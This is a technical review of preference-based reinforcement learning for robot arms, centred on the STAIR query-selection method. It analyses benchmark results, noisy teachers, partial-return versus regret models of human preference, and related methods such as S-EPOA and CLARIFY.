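The comparison with PEBBLE is the most informative, because STAIR uses PEBBLE's learning method and most of its settings but selects queries differently. Some of the other comparisons are harder to interpret. RIME is designed to handle wrong answers, but here it ran with a teacher that never gives any. The published settings for MRN give an update interval for only one of the seven arm tasks, sweeping the block, so it is unclear how well MRN was tuned for the other six.

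All the arm tasks are also fairly short. The arm reaches for something and then moves it, and four of the seven tasks involve a door or a window. The benchmark has no equivalent of the longer fetching task that Luan and colleagues use to introduce the problem. If random queries waste more feedback in tasks with more stages, STAIR's lead should grow with the number of stages, but testing this would require longer tasks.

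### Success with fewer answers

To see how much feedback STAIR saves, Luan and colleagues varied the budget on one task, opening a door. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs. The last column is a rough 95% interval for the gap between the two methods, calculated from those standard deviations:

| Answers | STAIR | PEBBLE | Gap | Interval for the gap |
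|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.0 ± 23.2 | 20.0 ± 17.9 | 32.0 | 1 to 63 |
| 2,000 | 77.8 ± 11.7 | 28.8 ± 17.0 | 49.0 | 27 to 71 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 85.6 ± 12.8 | 14.4 | −1 to 30 |
| 10,000 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 92.5 ± 6.5 | 7.4 | −1 to 16 |

The result with 2,000 answers is strong even with so few runs. With 500 answers, STAIR is probably better, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. At the two largest budgets, STAIR has almost no room left to improve, so its lead has to shrink as PEBBLE catches up. The intervals are least reliable there because success rates can't go above 100%.

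Linear interpolation between the tested budgets suggests that PEBBLE would need about 3,200 answers to match STAIR's performance with 500, and about 4,600 to match its performance with 2,000. These are 6.5 and 2.3 times as many answers. Both ratios exceed two, the maximum under the sampling argument for a task with two equally common stages.

There are several possible reasons for this. An untrained arm rarely grasps the handle, so clips of it pulling are rare at first, and random pairs almost never compare two such clips. PEBBLE also uses disagreement sampling here, which may select pairs from different stages more often than random sampling does. Or STAIR may benefit from something other than matching stages.

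The budget also determines when the questions stop. If Luan and colleagues kept the standard pace of 50 answers every 5,000 steps, the 500-answer budget ran out after about 50,000 steps and the 10,000-answer budget after about a million. An arm that has hardly touched the door by step 50,000 can't provide clips of two different ways of opening it, whichever pairs the program picks. Results with a small budget therefore depend on how quickly a method gets started as well as how much it learns from each answer. Spreading the same 500 answers over all of training would help separate the two.

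PEBBLE's success rate is less certain than it looks in the table. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on a door-opening task, PEBBLE had an average success rate of 80% with 3,000 answers, though the runs varied widely. Linear interpolation between PEBBLE's results in the table gives only 48% for the same number of answers. Interpolating STAIR's results gives 85%, almost exactly what Hu and colleagues report for QPA. The experiments may have differed in how PEBBLE chose its queries or how long the agents trained, so comparing them provides only weak evidence. But the 32-point gap between the two PEBBLE figures is as large as STAIR's lead with 500 answers.

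### When the teacher makes mistakes

Luan and colleagues also tried two flawed teachers, on the door with 5,000 answers and on the block with 10,000. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The other, which they call inconsistent, mixes answers from two sources. The first source is wrong 20% of the time. The second is short-sighted: it counts each step 10% less than the step after it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight. A dash marks a combination for which they give no figure:

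| Task and method | Perfect teacher | 10% wrong | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| door, STAIR | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 98.5 ± 1.4 |
| door, PEBBLE | 85.6 ± 12.8 | 91.4 ± 6.6 | 88.8 ± 7.3 |
| door, RUNE | – | 63.2 ± 13.5 | 76.0 ± 13.3 |
| block, STAIR | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 49.1 ± 14.7 | 56.7 ± 11.2 |
| block, PEBBLE | – | 29.6 ± 11.7 | 29.9 ± 14.4 |
| block, RUNE | – | 11.8 ± 5.9 | 10.7 ± 8.8 |

On the door task, the teacher's mistakes hardly affect STAIR. PEBBLE even does slightly better with a flawed teacher than with a perfect one. That is presumably chance, and it shows that five runs are too few to measure differences of about five points reliably.

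The results are much less encouraging on the block task, where STAIR's success rate falls from about 91% to 49% when one answer in ten is wrong. It still beats PEBBLE by about 20 points, although the 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly 0 to 39. With the inconsistent teacher, the gap is about 27 points and the interval runs from 8 to 46. STAIR therefore probably keeps its lead over PEBBLE but loses almost half of its own success, which is a more cautious reading than Luan and colleagues' description of it as robust to imperfect feedback. To tell whether stage alignment makes an agent more or less sensitive to mistakes, we would need to know how far PEBBLE falls from its own result with a perfect teacher, which is one of the missing figures.

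The table also leaves out RIME, the only one of the five rival methods designed to handle wrong answers. This is the test in which RIME would have been most likely to do well.

How much wrong answers matter depends heavily on the task. In *LEMUR*, error rates of up to 15% did fairly little harm to a simulated runner. A slightly wrong reward may just make a runner a little slower, but it may make a robot arm push a block past the hole, which counts as a complete failure when results are measured by success rate.

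The kind of mistake matters too. The teacher that is wrong 10% of the time makes mistakes equally often on obvious and close queries, whereas people mostly make them on close ones. B-Pref's Bradley-Terry teacher is more like people in this respect. It is wrong less than 1% of the time when the total rewards of two clips differ by 5, but 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Two clips from the same stage will often have similar rewards, so this teacher would probably make more mistakes on STAIR's queries than on PEBBLE's. That could reduce STAIR's lead, and it would be easy to test because Luan and colleagues built STAIR on the B-Pref code.

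### Tasks without stages

On the walking and running tasks, Luan and colleagues report that STAIR did better than PEBBLE and about as well as the other methods. They claim only that it is competitive on these tasks.

These tasks serve as a control because they have no stages to match. If STAIR worked only by matching stages, it should have no advantage on them. Its lead over PEBBLE suggests that choosing pairs by temporal distance also helps in some other way, perhaps through the implicit curriculum that Luan and colleagues propose. The same effect may account for part of STAIR's lead on the arm tasks.

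The results against the other methods fit the stage explanation better. STAIR does only about as well as they do in walking and running but beats them on the arm tasks, as one would expect if matching stages matters. For QPA, though, the pattern may instead arise because QPA is stronger in walking and running, where it made its clearest gains in Hu and colleagues' own experiments.

Luan and colleagues also removed the part of QPA that creates extra training examples from each answered query, partly because none of the other methods has a similar component and partly because QPA's developers said it makes little difference on MetaWorld. The developers' comment doesn't cover the DMControl tasks, so the full version of QPA might have done better than STAIR in walking and running.

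A more direct test would take stage labels from the simulator. Its state shows whether the gripper is holding the handle, so a program could label every clip as reaching, pulling or both. Researchers could then run PEBBLE with one change, allowing only pairs that share a label. If this version did as well as STAIR, matching stages would be enough to explain STAIR's lead. If it fell well short, temporal distance would have to be helping in some way other than matching stages.

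### What a scripted teacher can show

No query is hard for a scripted teacher, so easier judgements can't explain STAIR's gains. The gains must come from what the reward model learns from the answers or how the agent uses the resulting reward. The benchmark therefore supports only the claim that same-stage answers are more useful.

If human teachers find it hard to compare reaching with pulling, STAIR would spare them those questions and should help more than it does in the benchmark. If they have more trouble comparing two similar reaches, it would help less.

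The true rewards also give STAIR some advantage. On MetaWorld, a clip from a later stage usually earns more than one from an earlier stage, so a scripted teacher tends to prefer later stages (a stage reward bias). A person who cares mainly about how smoothly the arm moves might have a much weaker bias, and Luan and colleagues' small test of human preferences doesn't establish how strong the bias is in people.

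### Do people see the same stages?

In a separate study, Luan and colleagues checked whether the pairs that STAIR selects look stage-aligned to people. They made 50 judgements per task themselves. For each pair, they watched two 50-step clips, each about two seconds long, and decided whether both came from the same stage. STAIR had selected some of the pairs and PEBBLE the others, and the pairs were in random order, so the judges didn't know which method had selected which. They judged a larger share of STAIR's pairs to be in the same stage.

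This is the best evidence that temporal distance is related to stages as people see them. The random order was a sensible precaution, particularly since the judges knew what they hoped to find. But the study is small, with only 25 judgements per method on each task if the 50 were split evenly. If both methods in fact produced same-stage pairs half the time, their observed shares would still differ by 20 points or more about one time in five.

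The comparison could also be unfair to PEBBLE for a reason unrelated to how it selects pairs. In their earlier test of human preferences, Luan and colleagues used only clips that began before step 100, because the expert had completed the task by then. They mention no such limit for this study. If an attempt lasts 500 steps and the arm opens the window within 100, the window is already open for the other 400. Two clips from this period clearly belong to the same stage, but comparing them gives no information about how to open a window.

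An agent that succeeds more often has more clips like these in its memory. If the pairs came from separate training runs, as seems likely, STAIR's agent probably had more of these clips than PEBBLE's. That alone could have raised STAIR's share of same-stage pairs. Ruling this out would require both methods to select from the same stored attempts.

Luan and colleagues' pictured examples show that queries can include finished tasks. PEBBLE selected a pair in which one clip shows a window that is already closed and the other shows the arm closing it. STAIR selected a pair in which the arm closes the window in two different ways. STAIR's pair is clearly more useful for learning how to close a window, but one pair from each method can't show how typical either is.

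The study by Luan and colleagues doesn't test their conclusion that STAIR makes labelling easier for people. The judges only decided whether the clips shared a stage, not which clip was better. Luan and colleagues report no answering times or difficulty ratings, and they never trained an agent on human answers, so it remains unknown whether STAIR helps when a person is the teacher.

An experiment of this kind need not take much human time. In *LEMUR*, members of the research team acted as two teachers for a simulated runner, one preferring speed and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each gave 200 answers about pairs of 50-step clips in less than 30 minutes. Trained separately on each teacher's answers, the runner learned long, bounding strides from the first and a low, crouched gait from the second. At that pace, the 500 answers for one run would take at most 75 minutes. Training STAIR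 and PEBBLE five times each on the door task would then take about twelve and a half hours of human time, which several people could share.

### A case in which the choice of queries mattered less

The choice of queries made much less difference in the *LEMUR* tests than in STAIR's. The *LEMUR* tests used a simulated runner and two scripted teachers, one that favoured speed and one that favoured saving energy.

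The standard version picks pairs at random. The alternative draws ten candidates for every query and keeps the pairs about which the reward model is most uncertain. It did consistently but only slightly better. LEMUR also tested different clip lengths, keeping the number of queries at 300 per teacher. Agents trained with clips of one or 35 steps learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, while the agent trained with 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

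Clip length had a larger effect than the choice of pairs, which is unsurprising because 300 queries show a teacher only 600 steps of behaviour with one-step clips, compared with 30,000 with 50-step clips. Longer clips also take people longer to watch, so a fair comparison might fix the teacher's total time instead of the number of answers. Clip length can't explain STAIR's lead over PEBBLE, however, because both use 50-step clips.

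There are several other reasons to expect a smaller effect in *LEMUR*:

- The program selected pairs by uncertainty alone, much as PEBBLE does in Luan and colleagues' comparisons. It made no attempt to match stages, and running has no obvious stages to match.
- All the queries came from an opening period of exploration, which lasted 100,000 steps for the runner. The teachers never saw how the agent behaved later, so careful selection could not direct their attention to a skill it had just acquired.
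- LEMUR fits a separate reward model for each teacher and trains six policies with different compromises between them. Each teacher's result comes from whichever policy suits that teacher best. Taking the best of six may hide some of the harm done by poorly chosen queries.

For these reasons, *LEMUR* doesn't contradict the door-opening results. It agrees fairly well with STAIR's results in walking and running, where a different way of choosing queries was enough to beat PEBBLE but not the other methods. However, *LEMUR* makes it harder to generalize from door opening to preference learning as a whole. *LEMUR* includes one MetaWorld task, closing a drawer, which would have been closer to STAIR's setting, but it tested query selection only on the runner.

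### Who has checked the results

Reviewers assessed the paper by Luan and colleagues before NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it for its main track in 2025. But reviewers rarely rerun experiments, and the team that developed STAIR produced the success rates for both STAIR and the competing methods. This matters most for the competing methods, because researchers tend to spend more time getting their own method to work, and the results of methods like PEBBLE can depend heavily on settings and luck.

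Luan and colleagues have released their code, so other teams can repeat the experiments. PEBBLE's 29% success rate on the door task with 2,000 answers would be a good result to check first, because STAIR's clearest lead depends on it and it looks low next to Hu and colleagues' result. About twenty runs per method would roughly halve the width of the intervals.

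## Do comparisons across stages carry information worth keeping?

If a program sorted clips perfectly by stage and only asked a teacher to compare reaching with reaching and pulling with pulling, it would learn how to reach and how to pull, but not whether pulling is better than reaching. It needs that information to choose whether the arm should hover near the handle or take hold of it.

STAIR ranks pairs by how close their clips are and rules none out, so it is less strict than this. The strict version is still worth studying because it shows what a learner gives up as its selection of pairs becomes stricter.

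### What within-stage answers leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between the two clips' reward sums. If both clips have $H$ steps and come from the same stage, adding a constant $c$ to every reward in that stage raises both sums by $Hc$ and leaves the gap unchanged. Every within-stage answer is then as probable as before, so the loss on these answers is also unchanged. This holds for each stage separately, so each stage has its own constant that within-stage answers can't determine.

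The constants can change which policy is best. Imagine an attempt of 100 steps in which the arm earns 0.2 per step while reaching and 1.0 per step while grasping. It needs 10 steps to get to the handle, after which it can grasp or go on hovering. Now add 1 to every reaching reward and subtract 0.8 from every grasping reward:

| Policy | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| stay in the reaching stage for all 100 steps | 20 | 120 |
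| move on to grasping after 10 steps | 92 | 30 |

The altered reward fits all the within-stage answers perfectly, and an arm trained on it would never grasp the handle.

In general, if the arm spends $n$ of $T$ steps reaching, constants of $c_r$ for reaching and $c_g$ for grasping add

$$n c_r + (T-n)c_g = T c_g + n(c_r - c_g)$$

to its total. The part $Tc_g$ is the same for every policy. The rest grows with the time spent reaching, so the harm comes from the difference between the constants. Here that difference is 1.8, and anything above 0.8, the true gap between the two rewards, is enough to make the arm stay. Discounting later rewards wouldn't help, because hovering now earns 1.2 per step and grasping only 0.2.

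In the abstract chain that Luan and colleagues use for their proofs, the agent always spends exactly one step in each stage, so this drawback of dropping cross-stage questions can't appear there.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe the same problem for a single constant added to the reward at every step. In a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Preferences between clips of equal length don't change. The problem arises only if attempts can end at different times, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why researchers so often give every attempt the same length. A fixed length makes a single constant harmless, but it doesn't help with separate constants for separate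 stages, because the agent still decides how to divide its time between the stages.

### How much cross-stage feedback would be enough?

In the 100-step example, one answer is enough to show the learner that it should move on from reaching to grasping. A teacher who compares 50 steps of reaching, worth 10, with 50 steps of grasping, worth 50, prefers the grasping. To fit that answer, the learned reward must be higher per step for grasping than for reaching, and moving on is the better policy exactly when this holds. Each additional stage adds one reward difference to learn, so a two-stage task like opening a window might need only a handful of such questions out of a budget of 2,000. Real rewards also vary within a stage, in which case one answer would put only a rough limit on the difference between stages.

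Knowing the order of the stages isn't always enough, though. Suppose a careful reach takes 12 steps and earns 0.5 per step, while a careless one takes 10 steps and earns 0.2 per step. If the arm grasps for the rest of the 100 steps at 1.0 per step, the careful reach totals 94 and the careless one 92. But if the learner has set the grasping reward at 3, the totals are 270 and 272, so the arm rushes. A teacher who never errs prefers pure grasping to pure reaching whether grasping is worth 1 or 3, so no number of those answers would correct the mistake.

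Clips that contain both stages can correct it. One 50-step clip might contain the careful reach followed by 38 steps of grasping, and another the careless reach followed by 40. The first is worth 44 and the second 42, so the teacher prefers the first. With grasping set at 3, the sums would be 120 and 122, so the program would have to lower the grasping reward to match the teacher's preference. The two clips start and end in the same place, so they are the kind of pair that the side terms of STAIR's distance favour.

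### Why STAIR may not lose this information

Clips that contain both reaching and pulling are probably common, since each of STAIR's clips lasts about half as long as an expert needs for the whole task. If an expert finishes in 100 steps and starts pulling at step 50, 49 of the 51 possible 50-step clips contain both. A beginner who spends most of the attempt reaching produces far fewer such clips.

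Comparing two clips that cross the boundary at the same point gives no information about the constants, because each constant changes both sums by the same amount. A more useful pair has one clip with 40 steps of reaching and 10 of grasping, and another with 10 of reaching and 40 of grasping. Their sums are 18 and 42 under the true rewards of 0.2 and 1.0, but 50 and 20 under the altered rewards, so the teacher's preference for the second clip rules out the altered rewards. STAIR discourages such pairs but does not exclude them. If the arm moves steadily, at 0.01 of temporal distance per step, the pair has a quadrilateral distance of about 0.40, compared with 0.25 for two identical reaches and 0.50 for a reach followed by a pull.

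Ensemble disagreement may also bring in cross-stage pairs when the learner needs them. If the teacher's answers don't determine the constants, reward models initialized with different random weights may well learn different ones. Their predictions for a reaching clip against a pulling clip will then differ widely, and under STAIR's default score strong disagreement can outweigh poor alignment. The pair then goes to the teacher, whose answer constrains the constants and reduces the disagreement. This wouldn't work if all the models learned the same wrong constant, because they would agree on the pair and it would get a low disagreement score.

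The effect of the reward model's generalisation is harder to assess. A table with one score per state could shift a whole stage up or down freely, but a neural network is unlikely to produce a large jump between the nearly identical states just before and just after the gripper closes, even if the true reward has one there. In the 100-step example, the reward is flat within each stage and jumps from 0.2 to 1.0 at the grasp. A smooth network trained only on within-stage comparisons would probably learn a flat reward throughout, which would give the arm no incentive to grasp. Luan and colleagues also restrict the reward model's output to between −1 and 1. This limits how large the constants can be, but still allows a reward of 0.9 for reaching and −0.9 for grasping.

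Robot arms trained with STAIR succeed nearly every time on most tasks, so the missing information must come from somewhere on those tasks. Luan and colleagues report how often people placed the two clips of a query in the same stage, but not how many single clips span two stages, so the source is hard to identify. Identifying it matters for anyone who wants to match stages more strictly than STAIR does, because shorter clips and a hard limit on distance would together remove two of the possible sources.

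Grid-world experiments provide direct evidence that a few comparisons between unlike clips can make a large difference. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences between short clips of a delivery van taking random actions. A reward fitted to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula often led to poor driving. They then added 50 artificial answers, each comparing a clip that reached the destination within three steps with one still under way after three. This made near-optimal driving more frequent for every data set and training-set size they tried.

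Knox and colleagues had the same difficulty with human answers. The rewards learned from their first batch of pairs led to policies that did worse than random movement, and they collected a second batch solely to fix this. In their grid worlds, the missing constant applied to the whole reward, and the useful pairs compared clips in which the task ended with clips in which it did not. But a finished task resembles a stage whose reward is known to be zero, so the remedy should carry over to reaching and grasping. It would be easy to try in STAIR by reserving, say, 5% of the queries for clips that are far apart.

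### Does the teacher add up rewards?

Everything so far assumes that a teacher's choice depends on the sum of rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, and they doubt that people judge clips by it. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clips, so the first clip has the higher partial return, though most people would presumably choose the second.

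Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from the same starting point. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent can still collect from state $s$. In a task without chance or discounting, a clip $\sigma$ that starts in $b$, earns a total of $R$ and ends in $e$ has

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(b) - \big(R + V^*(e)\big).$$

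Regret is the value available at the start, minus the sum of what the agent collected and what it can still collect. Perfect behaviour has a regret of zero. The probability of a choice still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with negative regret in place of the sum of rewards.

In the car example, suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −50. The escaping car starts in a state worth −1, since a scrape is its best possible outcome. It receives a reward of −1 and ends in a state worth 0, so its regret is zero. The other car starts in a state worth 0, receives a reward of 0 and ends in a state worth −50, so its regret is 50. The partial-return model gives the car heading for a crash a 73% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives it almost no chance.

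A comparison within one stage can teach more when the teacher judges clips by regret instead of total reward. In the earlier example, the arm has 100 steps ahead of it. A teacher might compare two 10-step clips from the reaching stage, one in which the arm goes to the handle and one in which it hovers where it started. Both clips earn 2, so a teacher who adds up rewards sees a tie. But the arm can still collect 90 after the first clip and only 82 after the second, because it then still has to reach the handle. Since 92 was available at the start, the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 8, and a teacher who judges by regret almost certainly prefers the first. Under the altered reward that pays for hovering, both clips would have zero regret, so the teacher's answer distinguishes the two rewards without any clip of grasping.

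Knox and colleagues prove a general version of this. A learner that assumes regret will find a reward with the same best policies as the true one if a teacher who judges by regret gives it unlimited answers about all possible pairs. They prove that partial return carries no such guarantee. Assuming regret takes more computation, because the learner must re-estimate the best achievable value each time it adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues manage this in small grid worlds with a simple form of reward by reusing estimates from a stored set of policies. It would be much harder for a robot arm with a neural reward model.

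If the teacher judges behavior by regret, an excellent reach and an excellent pull both have a regret of zero, so the teacher has no general preference for pulling and will prefer an excellent reach to a clumsy pull. This removes the stage reward bias, on which the strongest argument for matching stages depends, and cross-stage answers then reflect skill.

### Where the two accounts agree

Write $b_1, e_1$ and $b_0, e_0$ for the start and end states of two clips, and $R_1$ and $R_0$ for their reward sums. Subtracting one regret from the other gives

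$$\text{regret}(\sigma_0) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = (R_1 - R_0) + \big[V^*(e_1) - V^*(e_0)\big] - \big[V^*(b_1) - V^*(b_0)\big].$$

If the clips start in the same state, the last bracket is zero. If they also end in the same state, the other bracket is zero too. That leaves $R_1 - R_0$, the quantity in the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, so the two models predict the same choice probabilities. For example, suppose both clips start in a state worth 92 and end in one worth 80. If one has a reward of 12 and the other a reward of 9, their regrets are 0 and 3, so the rewards and the regrets both differ by 3. Knox and colleagues note a special case, in which the clips share a starting state and both run to the end of the task.

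This gives STAIR a justification that Luan and colleagues don't mention. The side terms of its distance favour pairs that start close together and end close together. For such pairs, it should matter less whether the teacher adds up rewards or judges decisions, so a program that assumes the wrong one should do less damage.

The argument holds only to the extent that states close in temporal distance also have similar value. If the arm can reliably get from $x$ to $y$ without losing reward on the way, then $x$ is worth at least as much as $y$, because a plan that starts in $x$ can always go through $y$. But $x$ may be worth much more. For example, an arm can push a block past the hole in a single step and be unable to bring it back, so the two states are close in one direction but very different in value. If attempts have a fixed length, value also depends on the time remaining, and STAIR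 doesn't match clips by time remaining.

Partial return and regret can also disagree when outcomes depend on chance, even about clips that start and end alike, because Knox and colleagues then measure regret by the expected result of each action instead of the actual one. For example, someone who buys a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but has still made a bad decision.

### Which account fits people better?

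Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on people recruited online, who judged clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van loses a little money with each move, gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. The participants first learned these amounts and drove the van themselves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

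Regret predicted the answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. The difference is real but small, and neither model predicts individual answers well. With the difference in partial return held constant, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which partial return can't explain.

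The labelling test by Luan and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their clips came from expert policies, and near-optimal behaviour has almost no regret at any stage of the task. Labellers who judged by regret should therefore have found most pairs nearly equal and chosen earlier and later clips about equally often, but they mostly preferred the later ones. Judging by partial return would explain this preference if later stages earn more reward, and so would rewarding visible progress.

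This test is too small to refute regret. Even an expert policy can make small mistakes, and these probably fall in the difficult early part of the attempt, since holding a window open is easy. Later clips would then have slightly less regret. More importantly, the delivery clips ranged from sensible to foolish, so the quality of the decisions could influence the answers, whereas the expert clips differed mainly in progress. People may well respond to both decision quality and progress.

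The scripted teachers in STAIR's main benchmark judge segments only by partial return. If people's judgments are closer to regret, cross-stage questions waste less of their time than the benchmark suggests, and STAIR's advantage with human teachers could be smaller. Running the benchmark with a scripted teacher that judges by regret would measure this effect. Luan and colleagues already train agents on the true reward for comparison, and those agents' estimates of future reward could approximate $V^*$.

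### When a program mistakes regret for reward

STAIR, like PEBBLE, fits its reward model with the partial-return formula regardless of how the teacher chooses answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the answers are based on regret, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which scores each action by how much worse it is than the best action in the same state. The best action scores zero and worse actions score below zero. Used as a reward, the exact advantage leads to the same best policies as the true reward, and an agent can learn from it faster because each score already reflects the long-term consequences. This may explain why the partial-return formula works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

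Comparisons within stages leave a constant in each stage's scores unidentified. When the arm is at the handle, the exact advantage is 0 for grasping and −0.8 for each step of hovering, since hovering earns 0.2 where grasping would earn 1.0. Once the arm has hold of the handle, continuing to grasp also scores 0. If the program compares only within stages, it could add 1 to every score in the reaching stage and subtract 0.8 from every score in the grasping stage without changing any of those comparisons. Hovering would then earn 0.2 per step and holding the handle −0.8, so an agent trained on these scores as rewards would hover.

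The 2023 experiments show this kind of failure in grid worlds, where the constant affects whether an agent ends the task. Knox and colleagues looked for loops, which are paths that return to the state they started from. An arm hovering by a handle is following a very short loop. If any loop has a positive total score, an agent that treats the scores as rewards can repeat it forever. They compared this agent with one that takes the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total score correctly predicted which would do better.

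Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because a constant that applies to a whole stage raises the score of every action in a state by the same amount. At the handle, grasping scores 1 and hovering 0.2, so the arm grasps. A learner that acted this way could ask only within-stage questions without the constants affecting its choices. But this works only if the teacher judges by regret. If the teacher adds up rewards instead, the scores cover only what each action earns immediately. In the example, approaching the handle and hovering both earn 0.2, so the arm would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

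### Can people be led to judge in a particular way?

Instead of finding out how people judge, one could try to make them judge as the program assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery task in three ways. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to work it out for themselves, or only changed the question. They also trained one group on the delivery task and then had them judge a different game with a spaceship. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended model, first for people left alone and then for people they had tried to influence:

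| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| showing the figure for each clip | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| training in the same task | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| training in a different task | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| changing only the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the figures worked for both models, but it requires knowing the true reward, which is what the program is meant to learn. Training also worked for both models within the same task. In the new game, training moved people towards partial return but not towards regret, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. The people trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating.

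In all four comparisons, the preferences of people whom the researchers had not tried to influence were closer to regret than to partial return. This supports the 2022 result, although much the same group of researchers ran both studies in similar grid worlds. It also left less room to move people's preferences towards regret.

Changing the question is the easiest method and the one closest to STAIR's labelling test. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes clearly shifted people's preferences towards partial return, while asking which reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. Luan and colleagues also asked about outcomes, which strengthens the suspicion that their instructions favoured later clips.

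Repeating the labelling test, but asking some people about outcomes and others about decisions, would show how much the wording of the question mattered. It would also test the matched-endpoints argument. If the two accounts agree on clips that start and end alike, the wording should change fewer answers on STAIR's pairs than on PEBBLE's.

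## How else can a learner find segments that people can tell apart?

A teacher can't give a useful answer about two clips that look the same, however researchers word the question. STAIR may make this problem worse, because it favours clips that start and end in similar situations. Several other methods, none of which use stages, look for pairs that people can tell apart.

### Clips that show different skills

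*S-EPOA*, which comes from largely the same team as STAIR, addresses almost the opposite problem, that people struggle to compare clips with similar rewards. Its developers themselves judged 60 pairs of 50-step clips at each of several differences in total reward. Their choices matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They say disagreement sampling makes such mistakes common because reward models tend to disagree most about clips with similar rewards.

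Their remedy begins before the teacher answers anything. The policy receives an extra input $z$, a list of ten numbers that selects a skill, and the agent practises with an artificial reward of the form

$$r = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s).$$

Here $q(s \mid z)$ is a network's estimate of how likely state $s$ is under skill $z$, and $p(s)$ is how common the state is overall. The reward is highest for states that are typical of one skill and rare otherwise, so different values of $z$ come to produce different behaviour. PEBBLE rewards only rarity in its opening period.

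Once training with the teacher begins, another network, $R(z)$, learns to predict how much reward an attempt with skill $z$ will earn according to the current reward model. The program scores a pair of clips from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ by

$$I = \big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\big(1 + d_{\text{state}}\big),$$

where $d_{\text{state}}$ is the ensemble disagreement. It rescales both measures to between 0 and 1. The first factor compares predicted rewards rather than behaviour, so two skills that look completely different count as alike if they earn the same.

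To test this, the developers used a scripted teacher that guesses when two clips come from attempts with similar total rewards. In the strictest version, it guesses whenever the totals differ by less than 30% of the recent average. The table shows the share of queries it could tell apart, and the share of wrong answers that follows if half of its guesses are wrong:

| Task | Told apart, disagreement | Told apart, S-EPOA | Wrong, disagreement | Wrong, S-EPOA |
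|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% | 34% | 26% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% | 38% | 27% |
| four legs, walking | 36% | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| four legs, running | 25% | 29% | 37% | 36% |

The improvement is clear for the two-legged bodies and tiny for the four-legged one. The test also favours S-EPOA, because the teacher's guessing depends on the total reward of whole attempts, which is what $R(z)$ predicts. A person sees only the clips, so they couldn't tell two identical reaches apart even if one attempt went on to open the window and the other failed.

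In a small human test, labellers matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's queries than on those of three other methods. Each method had only three runs of 20 answers, so the test supports the idea but gives little evidence about the size of the effect.

Better queries only partly explain why S-EPOA learns well. It practises its skills for 500,000 to a million steps, compared with 9,000 steps of exploration for PEBBLE. When the developers tested the components separately on the four-legged runner, this practice helped a great deal however the program chose its queries. S-EPOA also had an advantage when the teacher never guessed, so avoiding mistakes can't account for all of that advantage.

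### Learning from "I can't tell"

When a teacher may decline to choose between two clips, their refusals show which clips look alike to them. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to choose later queries. The method works offline, from a fixed set of recorded attempts. It trains a network to turn each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and aims to give distant embeddings to clips that people can easily tell apart.

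Two losses shape the embeddings. The ambiguity loss moves two clips apart if the teacher could choose between them and together otherwise. The quadrilateral loss, which is unrelated to STAIR's quadrilateral distance, takes two answered queries at a time. It moves the two winners towards each other and the two losers towards each other, and it moves each winner away from the other query's loser. This can be wrong for some pairs of queries, since the winner of a comparison between two bad clips may be worse than the loser of one between two good clips. Over many answers, though, better clips win more often, so good and bad clips should still separate.

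On a task of sweeping a block into a hole, the success rate was 40% with neither loss, 53% with only the ambiguity loss, 62% with only the quadrilateral loss and 68% with both. Knowing which clip the teacher preferred apparently helped more than knowing which pairs the teacher couldn't judge, although the results varied a lot between runs.

To choose queries, the program works out how often the teacher gave a clear answer at each embedding distance. Let $c(d)$ be that share. The program computes two weights, one proportional to $\max(0,\, 2c(d)-1)$ and the other to $c(d)/(1-c(d))$, scales each to sum to 1, and averages them. It then keeps or rejects random pairs so that distances with a higher weight become more common. Suppose there are only three distances:

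| Embedding distance | Clear answers | Share of random pairs | Weight | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 30% | 50% | 0.04 | 8% |
| medium | 60% | 30% | 0.25 | 32% |
| long | 80% | 20% | 0.71 | 60% |

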